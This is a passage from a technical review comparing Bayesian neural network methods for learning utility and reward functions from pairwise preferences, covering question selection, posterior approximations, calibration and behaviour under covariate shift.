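Huang and colleagues used layers of 100 and 10 tanh units. For options with six attributes and a single output, that makes 1,721 weights. They fit a variational approximation q(w) to the posterior by minimising

loss = KL(q(w) ‖ p(w)) − average over q of log P(D | w)

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from the prior. For a single weight with prior variance v and a Gaussian q with mean m and standard deviation s, it equals ½·[(s² + m²)/v − 1 − ln(s²/v)]. The second term rewards weights that give a high probability to the expert's answers.

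If v is 0.1 and q has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the divergence is 1.95. Raising the probability of one answer from 0.5 to 0.95 lowers the loss by 0.64, so it takes just over three such answers to offset the divergence for this one weight. If the prior gives every answer a probability near one half, 50 answers can lower the loss by at most about 35. Divided evenly among the 1,721 weights, that reduction is enough to offset moving each one by a fifth of its prior standard deviation. Most weights therefore stay near the prior even when the utility function has changed a good deal.

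Huang and colleagues minimised the loss with Bayes by Backprop (Charles Blundell and colleagues, 2015). This method draws a standard normal number ε for each weight, sets w = m + s·ε, computes the loss at those weights, and uses the gradient to update m and s. Writing a random draw this way is called the reparameterisation trick. *Preference Construction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also uses the trick, because the simpler gradient estimate can be very noisy. Its utility function adds up separate scores for each attribute.

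Bayes by Backprop usually fits an independent Gaussian to each weight, which distorts the uncertainty when the weights are correlated in the true posterior. If two weights each have a posterior variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.95, the best independent approximation gives each a variance of only 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. An interval for their sum is then about 4.5 times too narrow, and an interval for their difference is 1.4 times too wide. Comparisons tend to produce such correlations because they determine the ratios of weights better than their size. The same fitted network may therefore give intervals that are too narrow for some utility differences and too wide for others.

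### Choosing the next question

Experts get tired, so the algorithm refits the network after every answer and then looks for the most informative question among 2,000 candidate pairs. It uses a rule called BALD (Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement), which picks the pair whose answer has the highest mutual information with the weights. That is the amount by which the answer should reduce uncertainty about the weights, on average over the possible answers:

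information = h(average of p_w) − average of h(p_w)

Here p_w is the probability of choosing a under one draw of the weights, and h(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty, in bits, of a choice with probability p. Huang and colleagues average over 100 draws.

| Probability of a in the draws | h of the average | Average of h | Information in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in every draw | 1 | 1 | 0 |
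| 0.95 in half, 0.05 in the other half | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 in every draw | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 0.88, 0.73 and 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.15 |

In the first row, the expert is equally likely to choose either option under every candidate utility function, so the answer gives no information about which function is right. In the second row, the draws split into two groups. If the expert chooses a, the odds in favour of the first group rise from 1:1 to 19:1, and the uncertainty about which group is right falls from 1 bit to 0.29 bits. A rule that selected pairs only by whether their average probability was near one half would not distinguish between these two rows.

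The rule has three weaknesses. It looks only one answer ahead, whereas *Preference Construction* searches through sequences of future questions. It counts all information about the weights, including information about designs that nobody would want, which Huang and colleagues name as a limitation. It also computes information from the variational approximation, so any distortion in the approximation's spread distorts the result.

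Carvalho Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) applied Bayesian question selection to preferences about text from language models, and found that naive estimates of epistemic uncertainty led to redundant questions. They added a term that favours variety among the prompts, and needed 33% to 68% fewer labels on two datasets of human preferences. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports that most neural methods have relied on ensembles or on dropout, which switches off random units, so variational networks are not the usual source of disagreement in this work.

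### Accuracy on three datasets

Huang and colleagues tested the network on three datasets with known numerical targets, from which they generated the expert's answers. Each run began with one random pair, continued with 50 or 100 chosen questions, and ended with a test on 1,000 held-out pairs. They compared the network with Chu and Ghahramani's Gaussian process, which also chose its questions by mutual information. The table gives the average share of correct predictions over 20 runs.

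| Dataset | Questions | Gaussian process | Bayesian neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer processors (6 attributes) | 50 | 67.3% | 81.1% |
| | 100 | 69.5% | 84.4% |
| Boston housing (13 attributes) | 50 | 67.4% | 83.4% |
| | 100 | 69.3% | 85.9% |
| Pyrimidine molecules (27 attributes) | 50 | 71.0% | 79.6% |
| | 100 | 79.3% | 86.6% |

The network leads by 7 to 17 percentage points, and the standard deviations between runs are about 2 to 4 points. The published standard deviations for housing and pyrimidines are identical in all four cells, which looks like a copying error. The network also had to generalise to processors it had not seen, because the 51 pairs in the shorter runs include at most 102 of the 209 processors.

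The Gaussian process may have been a weak baseline. In Chu and Ghahramani's tests, with 100 to 1,000 training pairs, it was right 82% to 88% of the time. Wang and colleagues reached 82% to 92% accuracy with a Gaussian process and only 10 or 20 comparisons, although they used smooth simulated utilities. Studies also differ on which model is faster. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the network took under a minute for 50 questions and the Gaussian process took 15 to 17 minutes. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a single Gaussian process fit took less than half a second, while a variational network took one to two minutes.

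The experiment didn't test random questions or an ordinary, non-Bayesian network, so it can't show how much of the accuracy comes from having a posterior. If the network had been clearly more accurate than the same network trained on random questions, that would have been indirect evidence that its posterior draws disagree on the most informative questions.

Huang and colleagues also don't report calibration error or interval coverage, and accuracy doesn't measure either. A network that is right on 81.1% of pairs would be underconfident by 21 points if it gave its predicted winners an average probability of 0.6, and overconfident by 18 points if that average were 0.99.

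### From the utility function to the optimiser

Comparisons don't determine the scale of the network's utilities, so those utilities can't serve directly as predictions of test results. Huang and colleagues therefore use two networks that share their hidden layers but have separate output layers, one for the expert's utility and one for the measured results. The shared layers represent the shape common to both, and the second output layer learns the scale of the results. Huang and colleagues rejected using the fitted posterior as the prior for the optimiser's network because training on results with a different scale might erase what had been learned from the comparisons. The comparisons supply half the weight in the training loss at the first test and about 7% by the fiftieth.

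Simulated experts answered 100 questions using the true function plus a smooth random error, which was set so that their answers were right 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Experts who were right 50% of the time did harm, but those who were right at least 60% of the time never made the final result worse than standard optimisation. The gains were largest in the early tests. At 80% accuracy, the search was between 1 and 25 times as fast as standard optimisation, depending on the function.

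Ten questions could also do harm, and Huang and colleagues suspect that the network overfits on so few answers. A good posterior would still be wide after ten answers, so if they are right, either the network was too certain or the second stage ignored the uncertainty. The shared layers and the fixed weighting of the loss make the latter quite possible.

They then tested real people. For each of three two-dimensional functions, eight students looked at plots for two minutes, then answered 25 questions from memory about which of two points had the higher value. On average, they were right 71.5%, 70% and 76.5% of the time, with individual scores from 52% to 88%. Someone guessing at random would reach 72% about once in 46 attempts, and 16 of the 24 scores were at least that high. Optimisation was markedly faster with the learned utility than without it, over 20 tests and 10 random starts per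 person.

This experiment also shows that a posterior can describe a person's belief accurately, with a narrow interval, even when the belief is wrong. A student who remembers a valley in the wrong place will give wrong answers that agree with one another, and a posterior fitted to those answers can mislead the optimiser.

### Why 50 comparisons could be enough

The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network in the previous section needed about 2,000 comparisons to fit a curve with one input, so 50 seem very few for processors with six attributes. Part of the explanation is that ranking pairs correctly is easier than fitting the utilities closely. If true and predicted utilities follow a joint Gaussian distribution with correlation ρ, the share of correctly ordered pairs is ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π. An accuracy of 81.1% then requires a correlation of only 0.83, so the predictions may leave nearly a third of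 the variance in utility unexplained. An accuracy of 95% requires a correlation of 0.99.

That can't be the whole explanation, because Huang and colleagues also fitted two curved functions of one variable. After 50 error-free comparisons, the network had recovered the order of the values well enough for the shape to be recognisable.

Choosing the questions probably helped, since the 2,000 comparisons were random. In the two-weight example, answers to n random questions shrink the half-width of the cone of possible weights to about 180/(n + 1) degrees. A question that splits the remaining cone down the middle cuts the half-width in half. Six such questions reduce it to 2.8 degrees, which takes 63 random ones. With 1,721 weights, no question can split the possibilities evenly in every relevant direction, so the saving is likely to be smaller.

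The priors also differ. Wang and colleagues gave every weight a variance of 1, while Huang and colleagues write their prior as N(0, 0.1). If 0.1 is the variance and the output layer has the same prior, ten tanh units with values between −1 and 1 give a utility with a prior standard deviation of at most 1, leaving aside the additive constant. (If 0.1 is the standard deviation, the limit is 0.32.) Wang and colleagues' units have no upper limit, so their prior allows much larger and steeper utilities. A small prior scale pulls choice probabilities towards one half without changing the order of the options, so it doesn't reduce ranking accuracy.

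Nobody seems to have varied these factors one at a time. The obvious experiment would be to keep Wang and colleagues' curve and sampler and change first the prior, then the questions.

### A monotonic ensemble

Wang and colleagues gave up on Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and trained an ensemble of eight networks instead. In their design problems, a higher value on any objective, such as a car's speed, should never lower the utility. To build this in, they make every weight positive with an exponential transformation. Positive weights guarantee this property only if the activation function never decreases, and Swish, the one they chose, decreases slightly for inputs below about −1.28. The sigmoid and the leaky ReLU, which never decrease, did about as well in their optimisation tests.

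Each network minimises a hinge loss. If the decision maker prefers a to b, the loss is max(0, 1 − α·(u(a) − u(b))), where α is a positive number learned in training. The loss reaches zero once u(a) exceeds u(b) by 1/α, and training stops when the loss is zero for all pairs. The method uses no likelihood, and the spread among the eight networks depends on both the stopping rule and their random starting points.

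Wang and colleagues choose questions by looking for pairs whose better option has a high expected utility, which directs the search towards good designs. They compute this expectation as if the two options' utilities were independent. For two options with mean utilities of 1 and 0, standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the expected utility of the better one is 1.00, but the independent formula gives 1.20. Yet the independent version generally did better when the answers contained noise, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the networks may learn wrong correlations from noisy answers. If so, intervals over utility differences may also be unreliable, because they depend on those correlations.

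In 20 optimisation runs on each of six problems, the ensemble found better designs than the other methods that learned preferences, except that a linear model did slightly better where the true utility was linear. Removing the monotonicity constraint or using one network instead of eight made the results worse. The ensemble made progress even in a problem where the noise was nearly as large as the range of utility, because monotonicity provides information that noise can't remove. The same assumption would fail for Alice, who likes 19 degrees better than 15 or 23. All eight networks would agree on a function that rises with temperature, so the ensemble would appear certain despite being wrong.

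Wang and colleagues score uncertainty by the average probability the model gives to the preferred option. Used alone, this score rewards overconfidence, but together with accuracy it allows a rough check of calibration. The score and accuracy below are averages over the six problems after 10 or 20 comparisons, and the last column gives the constant probability for the predicted winner that would produce both figures.

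| Model | Accuracy | Average probability of the preferred option | Implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Variational monotonic network | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Monotonic ensemble | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.996 |

Confidence varies from pair to pair, but this is unlikely to change the conclusions for the Gaussian process and the ensemble. The Gaussian process must have been underconfident, because no set of confidences that fits its figures averages above 0.78. The ensemble was overconfident unless the winners it wrongly predicted had an average probability of only about 0.52, which would mean that nearly all its wrong predictions were close to even odds. The accuracies are all multiples of 0.02, as 50 test pairs per problem would produce, so the figures for single problems are imprecise.

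The variational network's position between the two depends partly on tuning. Wang and colleagues show that its spread changes with the multiplier on the divergence from the prior, and they picked the value that looked like a good balance.

### Coverage on simulated choices

*Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice* (2025) tests the intervals themselves, using simulated choosers whose utility functions are known. It examines the marginal rate of substitution, which is the amount of one attribute a person would accept in exchange for one unit of another. For the utility x₁ + 2·x₂, one unit of the second attribute is worth two units of the first. The rate is still 2 for 10·x₁ + 20·x₂, or for any other increasing transformation of the utility, so an interval for the rate doesn't depend on how the utility scale's zero and unit are chosen.

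With 1,000 choices, the credible intervals from a fully connected network often missed the true rate of substitution, whichever pair of attributes was involved. The intervals contained the true rate more often with 10,000 choices. Even 1,000 choices is at least ten times as many as Huang and colleagues collected from any expert. A network could fail this test and still rank most pairs of options correctly, because rates of substitution depend on the slopes of the utility function, which are harder to learn than the order of the options.

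## Five approximate posteriors compared on robot-control preferences

Preference data are also scarce in robotics. Instead of demonstrating a task, a person can watch two short clips of a robot's movements and pick the better one. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, points out that each answer gives little information, because it reveals one choice between clips, while a demonstration reveals an action at every step.

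In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Yutai Zhou and Erdem Bıyık compared five ways of approximating the posterior from about 60 such answers. Their utility function is a neural network that assigns a reward to each state of the robot, such as the positions and speeds of its joints. The utility R of a clip is the sum of these rewards over its 50 steps, and the probability of choosing clip a over clip b follows the Bradley–Terry model, σ(β·(R(a) − R(b))). The network has two hidden layers of 64 units. It has 5,377 weights when each state is described by 17 numbers, as for a simulated two-legged walker. Sixty answers leave most directions in weight space undetermined, so the choice of approximation strongly affects the intervals.

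### What varies between the draws

The five networks in the deep ensemble differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. As in Wang and colleagues' ensemble, the spread of their predictions is not set by a posterior. With five networks, the share that scores one clip higher than another can only be a multiple of 20%.

Dropout trains a single network and randomly removes each weight with probability 0.3, in both training and prediction. Each random pattern of missing weights counts as a draw. The rate stays at 0.3 however many answers arrive, so in a model with a single weight, 30% of the draws would have a utility difference of zero whether there were ten answers or ten thousand. Larger networks can partly compensate for this, but Zhou and Bıyık cite earlier work in which dropout approximated posteriors poorly.

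The Laplace approximation, which Chu and Ghahramani applied to utilities, here fits a single Gaussian to the posterior over all the network's weights. That Gaussian leaves out any skew in the posterior and any other region of weight space that explains the answers equally well.

Last-layer Markov chain Monte Carlo trains the whole network by gradient descent, freezes the hidden layers, and samples only the output weights. The sampler is a version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo that sets its own path lengths. The outputs of the 64 hidden units act as fixed features, and the utility is a weighted sum of them. With a Gaussian prior, the posterior over those 64 weights has a single peak, which makes it much easier to sample than the posterior over a whole network. But every draw uses the same features, so if the hidden layers have missed something about the robot's motion that matters to the person,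 no draw will include it.

Zhou and Bıyık introduced PreferenceEKF, which keeps a Gaussian over 200 directions in weight space and allows no change in any other direction. The five approximate posteriors do not include variational inference, which Huang and colleagues used.

### The Laplace approximation for comparisons

The formula is simplest for a utility that is a weighted sum of features, u(x) = w·x. Let dᵢ be the features of the chosen option minus those of the rejected one in comparison i, and let each weight have a Gaussian prior with mean zero and precision λ. Apart from a constant, the negative log posterior under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 is

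L(w) = −Σᵢ log σ(w·dᵢ) + (λ/2)·|w|²

Write pᵢ = σ(w·dᵢ) for the probability the weights give to the choice the person made. The derivative of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), so the gradient of L is

−Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ)·dᵢ + λ·w

At the best-fitting weights ŵ, this is zero. The answers pull the weights in the directions dᵢ, most strongly where the model had found the answer improbable, and the prior pulls them back towards zero. Differentiating again gives the curvature:

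H = Σᵢ pᵢ·(1 − pᵢ)·dᵢdᵢᵀ + λ·I

The outer product dᵢdᵢᵀ is a matrix with the product of the jth and kth feature differences in row j, column k. Close to ŵ, L(w) is approximately L(ŵ) + ½·(w − ŵ)ᵀH(w − ŵ), which is the negative log of a Gaussian with mean ŵ and covariance H⁻¹. The precision (inverse covariance) is therefore the prior's precision plus one term for each comparison. A comparison adds no precision for features on which its two options agree, and the factor p·(1 − p) falls from 0.25 for a pair at even odds to 0.01 for a pair whose outcome the model predicts with 99% confidence.

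For a neural network, dᵢ becomes the difference between the gradients of the two utilities with respect to the weights. The second derivative also has a term containing the network's curvature, and common implementations drop this term.

An example with one weight is enough to show how the Gaussian narrows. The prior is standard normal, and each question offers two options that differ by 2 units on a single attribute.

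| Answers so far | Best-fitting weight | Precision | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One for the higher value | 0.52 | 1.77 | 0.75 |
| Two for the higher value | 0.74 | 2.21 | 0.67 |
| One for each value | 0 | 3 | 0.58 |

After the first answer, the best fit gives the choice a probability of 0.74, so the comparison adds 0.74 × 0.26 × 2², or 0.77, to the precision. A second answer in the same direction reduces the standard deviation from 0.75 to 0.67, but a contradictory one reduces it to 0.58. This is because the contradictory answer moves the best fit back to zero, where the model gives both comparisons even odds and each adds the most precision. A narrower interval therefore doesn't mean that the person has been consistent.

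The exact posterior after one answer has a mean of 0.61 and a standard deviation of 0.80. The Laplace approximation is centred too low and is slightly too narrow, because the exact posterior is skewed towards large weights.

Each pᵢ depends on ŵ, so every new answer changes all the terms in the sum. To avoid recomputing them, *RewardUQ* sets the factor p·(1 − p) to 1 for every pair, and each answer then adds one fixed term. Since the factor never exceeds 0.25, this overstates the information in each comparison at least fourfold. After one answer in the example, the standard deviation would be 0.45 instead of 0.75. *RewardUQ* also multiplies the widths by a constant, which can correct the average error but not the difference between close pairs and clear ones. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) also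 uses a Laplace approximation on a linear output layer, to choose questions for large reward models.

Zhou and Bıyık apply the Laplace approximation to all the weights, with a prior precision of 1,000. The comparisons can only add to that precision, so no weight can have a posterior standard deviation above 0.032, however few answers there are. Zhou and Bıyık describe the centre of the Gaussian as a maximum-likelihood fit, which would mean that the prior narrows the Gaussian without affecting its centre. Their Laplace results therefore reflect this choice of prior precision as much as the method.

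### PreferenceEKF: a Kalman filter in 200 dimensions

A Kalman filter tracks a hidden quantity, such as the position of an aircraft, from noisy measurements. It represents the quantity with a Gaussian distribution and updates the mean and covariance after each measurement. If the measurement is a nonlinear function of the quantity, the extended Kalman filter replaces the function with its tangent. In PreferenceEKF, the hidden quantity is the network's weights, and each answer is a measurement.

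A covariance matrix for 5,377 weights has 29 million entries, so Zhou and Bıyık restrict the weights to

θ = A·z + θ*

Here θ* is one fixed set of weights, z is a vector of 200 numbers, and the columns of A are 200 directions in weight space. The covariance of z has only 40,000 entries.

The directions come from a short warm-up. Zhou and Bıyık train the network on eight answered questions for 420 steps of gradient descent, discard the first 20 steps, and then save the weights at every second step. A singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in which a set of vectors varies, turns the 200 snapshots into 200 directions. They use the last snapshot as θ*.

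Each training step moves the weights along gradients from the eight answers. If those gradients changed little during the warm-up, the snapshots would vary mainly in about eight directions, and the remaining directions would reflect small changes in the gradients. This may explain why random directions worked as well as the computed ones, or better, once the subspace was large. PreferenceEKF with random directions also needs no warm-up data, and it still outperformed the other methods when no method had warm-up data.

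The belief about z starts as a Gaussian with mean zero and a variance of 0.07 in each direction. For a single weight with current mean m and variance s², the update after an answer is

g = p·(1 − p)·d
K = s²·g / (s²·g² + V)
new mean = m + K·(y − p)
new variance = s² − K·g·s²

Here d is the feature difference between the first option and the second, p is the predicted probability of the first, and y is 1 if the person chose it and 0 otherwise. The slope g measures how much p changes with the weight, and V is the assumed variance of the noise in the answer. If the model gave the chosen option a high probability, y is close to p and the answer hardly changes the mean. In 200 dimensions, s² becomes a matrix and d becomes the difference between two gradients, but the steps are the same. Zhou and Bıyık repeat the tangent calculation five times for each answer and add a variance of 0.0001 between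 answers so that later answers can still change the belief.

The size of V determines how quickly the intervals narrow. The update raises the precision by g²/V, or [p·(1 − p)]²·d²/V. This matches the Laplace term, p·(1 − p)·d², only if V equals p·(1 − p), the variance of a yes-or-no answer with probability p. Zhou and Bıyık set V to 0.07 for every pair. At even odds the correct variance is 0.25, so the filter treats the answer as 3.6 times as informative as it is under the Bradley–Terry model. Above about 92% confidence, the filter treats the answer as less informative than it is. In the one-weight example, the repeated update after one answer gives a mean of 0.76 and a standard deviation of 0.67, while the exact values are 0.61 and 0.80. The appendix describes a measurement as two probabilities, one for each clip, with independent noise. If the code follows that description, each answer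 counts twice and the intervals narrow even faster.

Zhou and Bıyık chose the variances by trying a range of values and found the method sensitive to each variance, so the width of the intervals depends partly on tuning. A large initial variance with a small V made the likelihood of held-out answers rise over the first few questions and then decline steadily. A small initial variance with a large V kept the model from learning much.

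### Likelihood and running time

The main experiment used 12 tasks from D4RL, a benchmark of recorded robot trajectories. The tasks include simulated walking and running, twirling a pen with a robot hand, and navigating mazes. Each method received the eight warm-up answers and then 60 more, either to random questions or to questions selected by the method from a pool of 150,000 pairs. Zhou and Bıyık repeated each task with 12 random seeds and scored the models by the log-likelihood of 3,000 held-out answers. The ensemble used its five members, and the other methods used 100 draws.

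The scores below are normalised areas under the whole learning curve. The second column shows how far PreferenceEKF was ahead of each method when both chose their questions, and the third shows how much each method gained from choosing questions instead of receiving random ones.

| Method | Lead of PreferenceEKF | Gain from choosing questions |
|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | n/a | 0.01 (p = 0.077) |
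| Last-layer sampling | 0.01 (p = 0.064) | 0.03 (p < 0.001) |
| Deep ensemble | 0.05 (p < 0.001) | 0.12 (p < 0.001) |
| Laplace | 0.21 (p < 0.001) | 0.04 (p = 0.011) |
| Dropout | 0.25 (p < 0.001) | −0.02 (p = 0.825) |

PreferenceEKF and last-layer sampling were about equally good. The type of posterior mattered more than how the questions were chosen. By subtraction, PreferenceEKF with random questions was about 0.04 ahead of the ensemble with chosen questions. Wang and colleagues had given up on sampling all of a network's weights and used an ensemble instead, but here sampling only the last layer outperformed an ensemble.

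PreferenceEKF had part of its lead by the end of the warm-up, when its likelihood was often much higher than the other methods'. Zhou and Bıyık suspect that the methods using gradient descent had overfitted the eight warm-up answers. The area under the whole curve includes this early lead as well as any later learning.

The number of draws also affected the ensemble. In a separate test with three seeds, its final log-likelihood rose from −0.52 with five networks to −0.31 with 100, then fell to −0.37 with 150. PreferenceEKF stayed between −0.22 and −0.29 throughout. If these are averages per pair, the geometric mean probability given to the person's choices was 0.60 with five networks, 0.73 with 100, and 0.75 to 0.80 with PreferenceEKF. Dropout scored between −0.61 and −0.82, and a model that always predicts 0.5 scores −0.69. In the main experiment, PreferenceEKF kept its lead when Zhou and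 Bıyık limited every method to five draws.

The methods differed much more in running time. With chosen questions, PreferenceEKF took 12 minutes, the ensemble about five times as long, the Laplace approximation 355 minutes, and last-layer sampling 780 minutes. PreferenceEKF processes each answer once, while the others go back over all the earlier answers whenever a new one arrives. When Zhou and Bıyık cut the other methods' training to match the amount of computation PreferenceEKF used, the ensemble, dropout and Laplace failed to converge, but last-layer sampling still worked.

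Zhou and Bıyık trained control policies on the recorded trajectories, using the learned rewards. The policies performed about equally well with every method's rewards, so better likelihoods did not lead to better control. They performed as well as or slightly worse than policies trained on the true reward. The training used the average reward over the draws, so this comparison does not test the intervals.

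### Which questions are worth asking

All the results above used information gain, the same rule as BALD. Zhou and Bıyık also tried two simpler rules. Entropy selects the pair whose averaged choice probability is closest to one half. Disagreement selects the pair for which the draws are most evenly split over the winner, measured by the variance of the predicted label. Three pairs show how the rules differ:

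| Probability of a in the draws | Entropy (bits) | Disagreement | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 in half, 0.05 in half | 1 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 0.55 in half, 0.45 in half | 1 | 0.25 | 0.007 |
| 0.55 in every draw | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |

Entropy is nearly the same for all three pairs. Disagreement excludes the third pair but rates the first two equally, although an answer to the second would tell us almost nothing about which draws are right. Only information gain accounts for how strongly the draws disagree.

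Information gain also worked best overall in the experiments, followed by disagreement and then entropy. With either of the simpler rules, PreferenceEKF and last-layer sampling still fitted the answers best, but their chosen questions were no better than random ones. Under disagreement, PreferenceEKF did very badly on one task with the pen and one in a large maze.

Even when PreferenceEKF chose questions by information gain, its advantage over random questions could be due to chance. Its posterior may be poor at identifying informative pairs, or it may learn most of what 60 answers can teach it even when the questions are random, and the results don't distinguish between these explanations. The ensemble gained the most from choosing its questions, but it also had more room to improve.

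Studies of language models report larger savings. Ji et al. (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, matched a standard preference-training method using about half as many human labels. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Active Reward Modeling*, argue that a good set of comparisons should explore the space of responses while favouring pairs with moderate reward differences. The one-weight formula shows why moderate differences help. If the best-fitting weight is 1, a comparison adds p·(1 − p)·d² to the precision. This amount is 0.20 when the difference d is 1, peaks at 0.44 when d is about 2.4, and drops to 0.09 when d is 6. A comparison therefore adds little when the options are too similar or so unequal that the winner is predictable. An earlier version of the same paper, *Reviving The Classics* (2025), reports strong and stable results from classical rules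 of experimental design applied to the last layer of a network. These rules choose the pairs that most improve a summary of H, such as its determinant.

### Does low calibration error show that the posterior is accurate?

Zhou and Bıyık evaluate the choice probabilities using expected calibration error with ten bins and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. For a prediction of 0.8 for option a, the squared difference is 0.04 if the person chooses a and 0.64 if not. PreferenceEKF had the lowest calibration error of the five methods. The ensemble with chosen questions had the lowest Brier score, and PreferenceEKF came second.

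It is unclear how much data these results cover. The figure's caption gives one task (Walker Medium Expert, a walking robot) and three seeds, but the appendix lists the figure among those that pool all 12 tasks. The appendix also contains calibration diagrams for all tasks and seeds, in which PreferenceEKF and last-layer sampling have the lowest error. It is safest to assume that the ranking by calibration error and Brier score rests on one task and three seeds.

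According to the appendix, every test pair lists the preferred clip second, so the correct label is always 1. That could invalidate the calibration error. If the bins contain the predicted probability of the preferred clip, the observed frequency in each bin is 1, and the formula reduces to one minus the average probability of the preferred clip. A model that is right on 70% of pairs and always gives its predicted winner a probability of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, but its error would be 0.42. If it always gave that winner a probability of 1, its error would fall to 0.30.

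The problem disappears if predictions are binned by the probability of the predicted winner, or if the evaluator counts each pair in both orders, as *RewardUQ* does. The diagrams cover only half of the probability range, which is consistent with the first remedy, because a predicted winner always has a probability of at least 0.5. The Brier score is the same for either order of a pair, so the problem doesn't affect the ensemble's narrow win on that measure.

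Calibration depends only on the averaged choice probability, so even if the figures are right, Zhou and Bıyık's calibration results don't establish that their method approximates the posterior well, as they take them to. Draws that agree and draws that differ widely can have the same average, like the two pairs at 0.66 in the earlier example. Information gain distinguishes such pairs because it is zero when the draws agree.

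Tuning weakens the inference further. Restricting the weights to 200 directions tends to make the intervals too narrow, as does treating close comparisons as more informative than they are. A larger initial variance widens them. If someone adjusts these settings until the held-out likelihood looks good, the errors may cancel in the average probability but not in the intervals for particular pairs.

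Because the true rewards were known, Zhou and Bıyık could have tested coverage directly by comparing the intervals for the 3,000 test pairs with the true utility differences, on the scale used to generate the answers. They don't report this comparison. A long run of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo over all 5,377 weights, on the same 68 answers, would provide a second check. If several chains agreed, they would be a reasonable substitute for the exact posterior. Neither test would establish how the intervals behave far from the recorded trajectories.

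### Simulated answers and human ones

The answers in the main experiment came from a simulated chooser. Zhou and Bıyık computed the true return of each clip, normalised it, and drew the answer from a Bradley–Terry model with β = 7, which made 5% to 15% of the answers wrong. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to those answers. The assumed form of the choice noise was therefore correct by construction, an advantage that no method has with real people. (Another passage in the appendix says that the clip with the higher return always won. In that case the chooser would have been more consistent than the model allows, which is a mild form of misspecification.)

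They also tested labels based on task outcomes rather than a model of choice. In real recordings from five robot arms, they paired successful attempts at a task with failed ones and counted the success as preferred. On the three tasks with enough of these pairs, PreferenceEKF and last-layer sampling again did best. These labels are still much less noisy than human opinions, because a success is always preferred to a failure.

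With crowd-sourced human labels for the 12 simulated tasks, none of the five methods predicted the answers well, and actively choosing the questions helped none of them. Zhou and Bıyık suggest that the annotators had different preferences, which would give the posterior several peaks that a single Gaussian can't represent. Yet the ensemble, whose members can settle on different peaks, did no better. Several peaks would also misdescribe a divided crowd, because each draw from the posterior is still one utility function meant to explain everyone's answers.

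It is just as plausible that the annotators judged the clips by qualities that the state variables don't capture well, such as how natural a movement looks, or that they made mistakes in ways that don't depend on the utility difference. Fitting the same models to one annotator's labels at a time would separate disagreement between annotators from these other causes. If the predictions were still poor, the problem would be the features or the model of how a single person chooses.

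## Whether the intervals widen away from the training data

A learned utility function is most useful for options that nobody has compared, and some of these will be unlike anything in the training data. Zhou and Bıyık's test pairs came from the same recordings as their training pairs, so they couldn't show whether the intervals widen for unfamiliar options. Two papers from 2021 tested unfamiliar inputs, using a sampler that came about as close to the exact posterior as computers then allowed. Both papers are about classifiers, mostly of images, but the failure they explain can arise even more easily when a model learns preferences.

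### Accurate sampling on ordinary and corrupted images

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a 20-layer network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. They used 512 specialised processors. Each draw took about an hour and 70,248 steps, and every step used all 40,960 training images. The 720 draws took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes over the training data. They recommend the method only as a reference for judging methods that need less computation.

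The network was tested on ordinary images and on copies with 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, each at five intensities. It was compared with a single network, an ensemble of 50, a variational network with an independent Gaussian for each weight, and SGLD, a sampler that needs less computation and adds noise to ordinary training steps.

| Method | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on corrupted images |
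|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| Ensemble | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| Variational network | 86.5% | 75.4% |
| Single network | 83.4% | 71.0% |

The sampler that approximated the posterior most closely was the best method on ordinary images but slightly the worst on corrupted ones. It lost almost 19 points, while the others lost 10 to 12. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that good performance on corrupted images may be a sign that a Bayesian method approximates the posterior poorly.

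The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo posterior's uncertainty was still informative. The test used the network's confidence in its predicted class to tell familiar images from images in two other datasets, and measured success by AUROC. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 0.857 and 0.881, slightly better than the ensemble, which scored 0.853 on both. A method designed for this task did better than either, especially on the second dataset, with scores of 0.882 and 0.991.

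They also fitted a curve with one input to 120 points in three separate clusters. The bands were narrow at the clusters and wide between and beyond them, and the true curve stayed within three standard deviations of the mean. This was a favourable test, because they had drawn the true curve from the same network and prior they used for the fit.

### Weights that keep their prior values

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) explains the loss of accuracy with an example from handwritten digits. The corner pixels in these images are always black, which is recorded as zero. The network multiplies each pixel by a weight, so the weight of a corner pixel has no effect on any training prediction. The likelihood is then the same for every value of that weight. If the prior treats the weight as independent of the others, its posterior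 equals its prior.

If a corner pixel is zero in every training image, the data don't constrain the weight attached to it, so each posterior draw gives that weight a random value from the prior. This does no harm until the pixel is nonzero in a new image. Each draw then multiplies the pixel by its random weight and passes the result to the next layer. A single best-fit network maximises the product of prior and likelihood, so it sets the weight to zero, the most probable value under the prior, and ignores the pixel.

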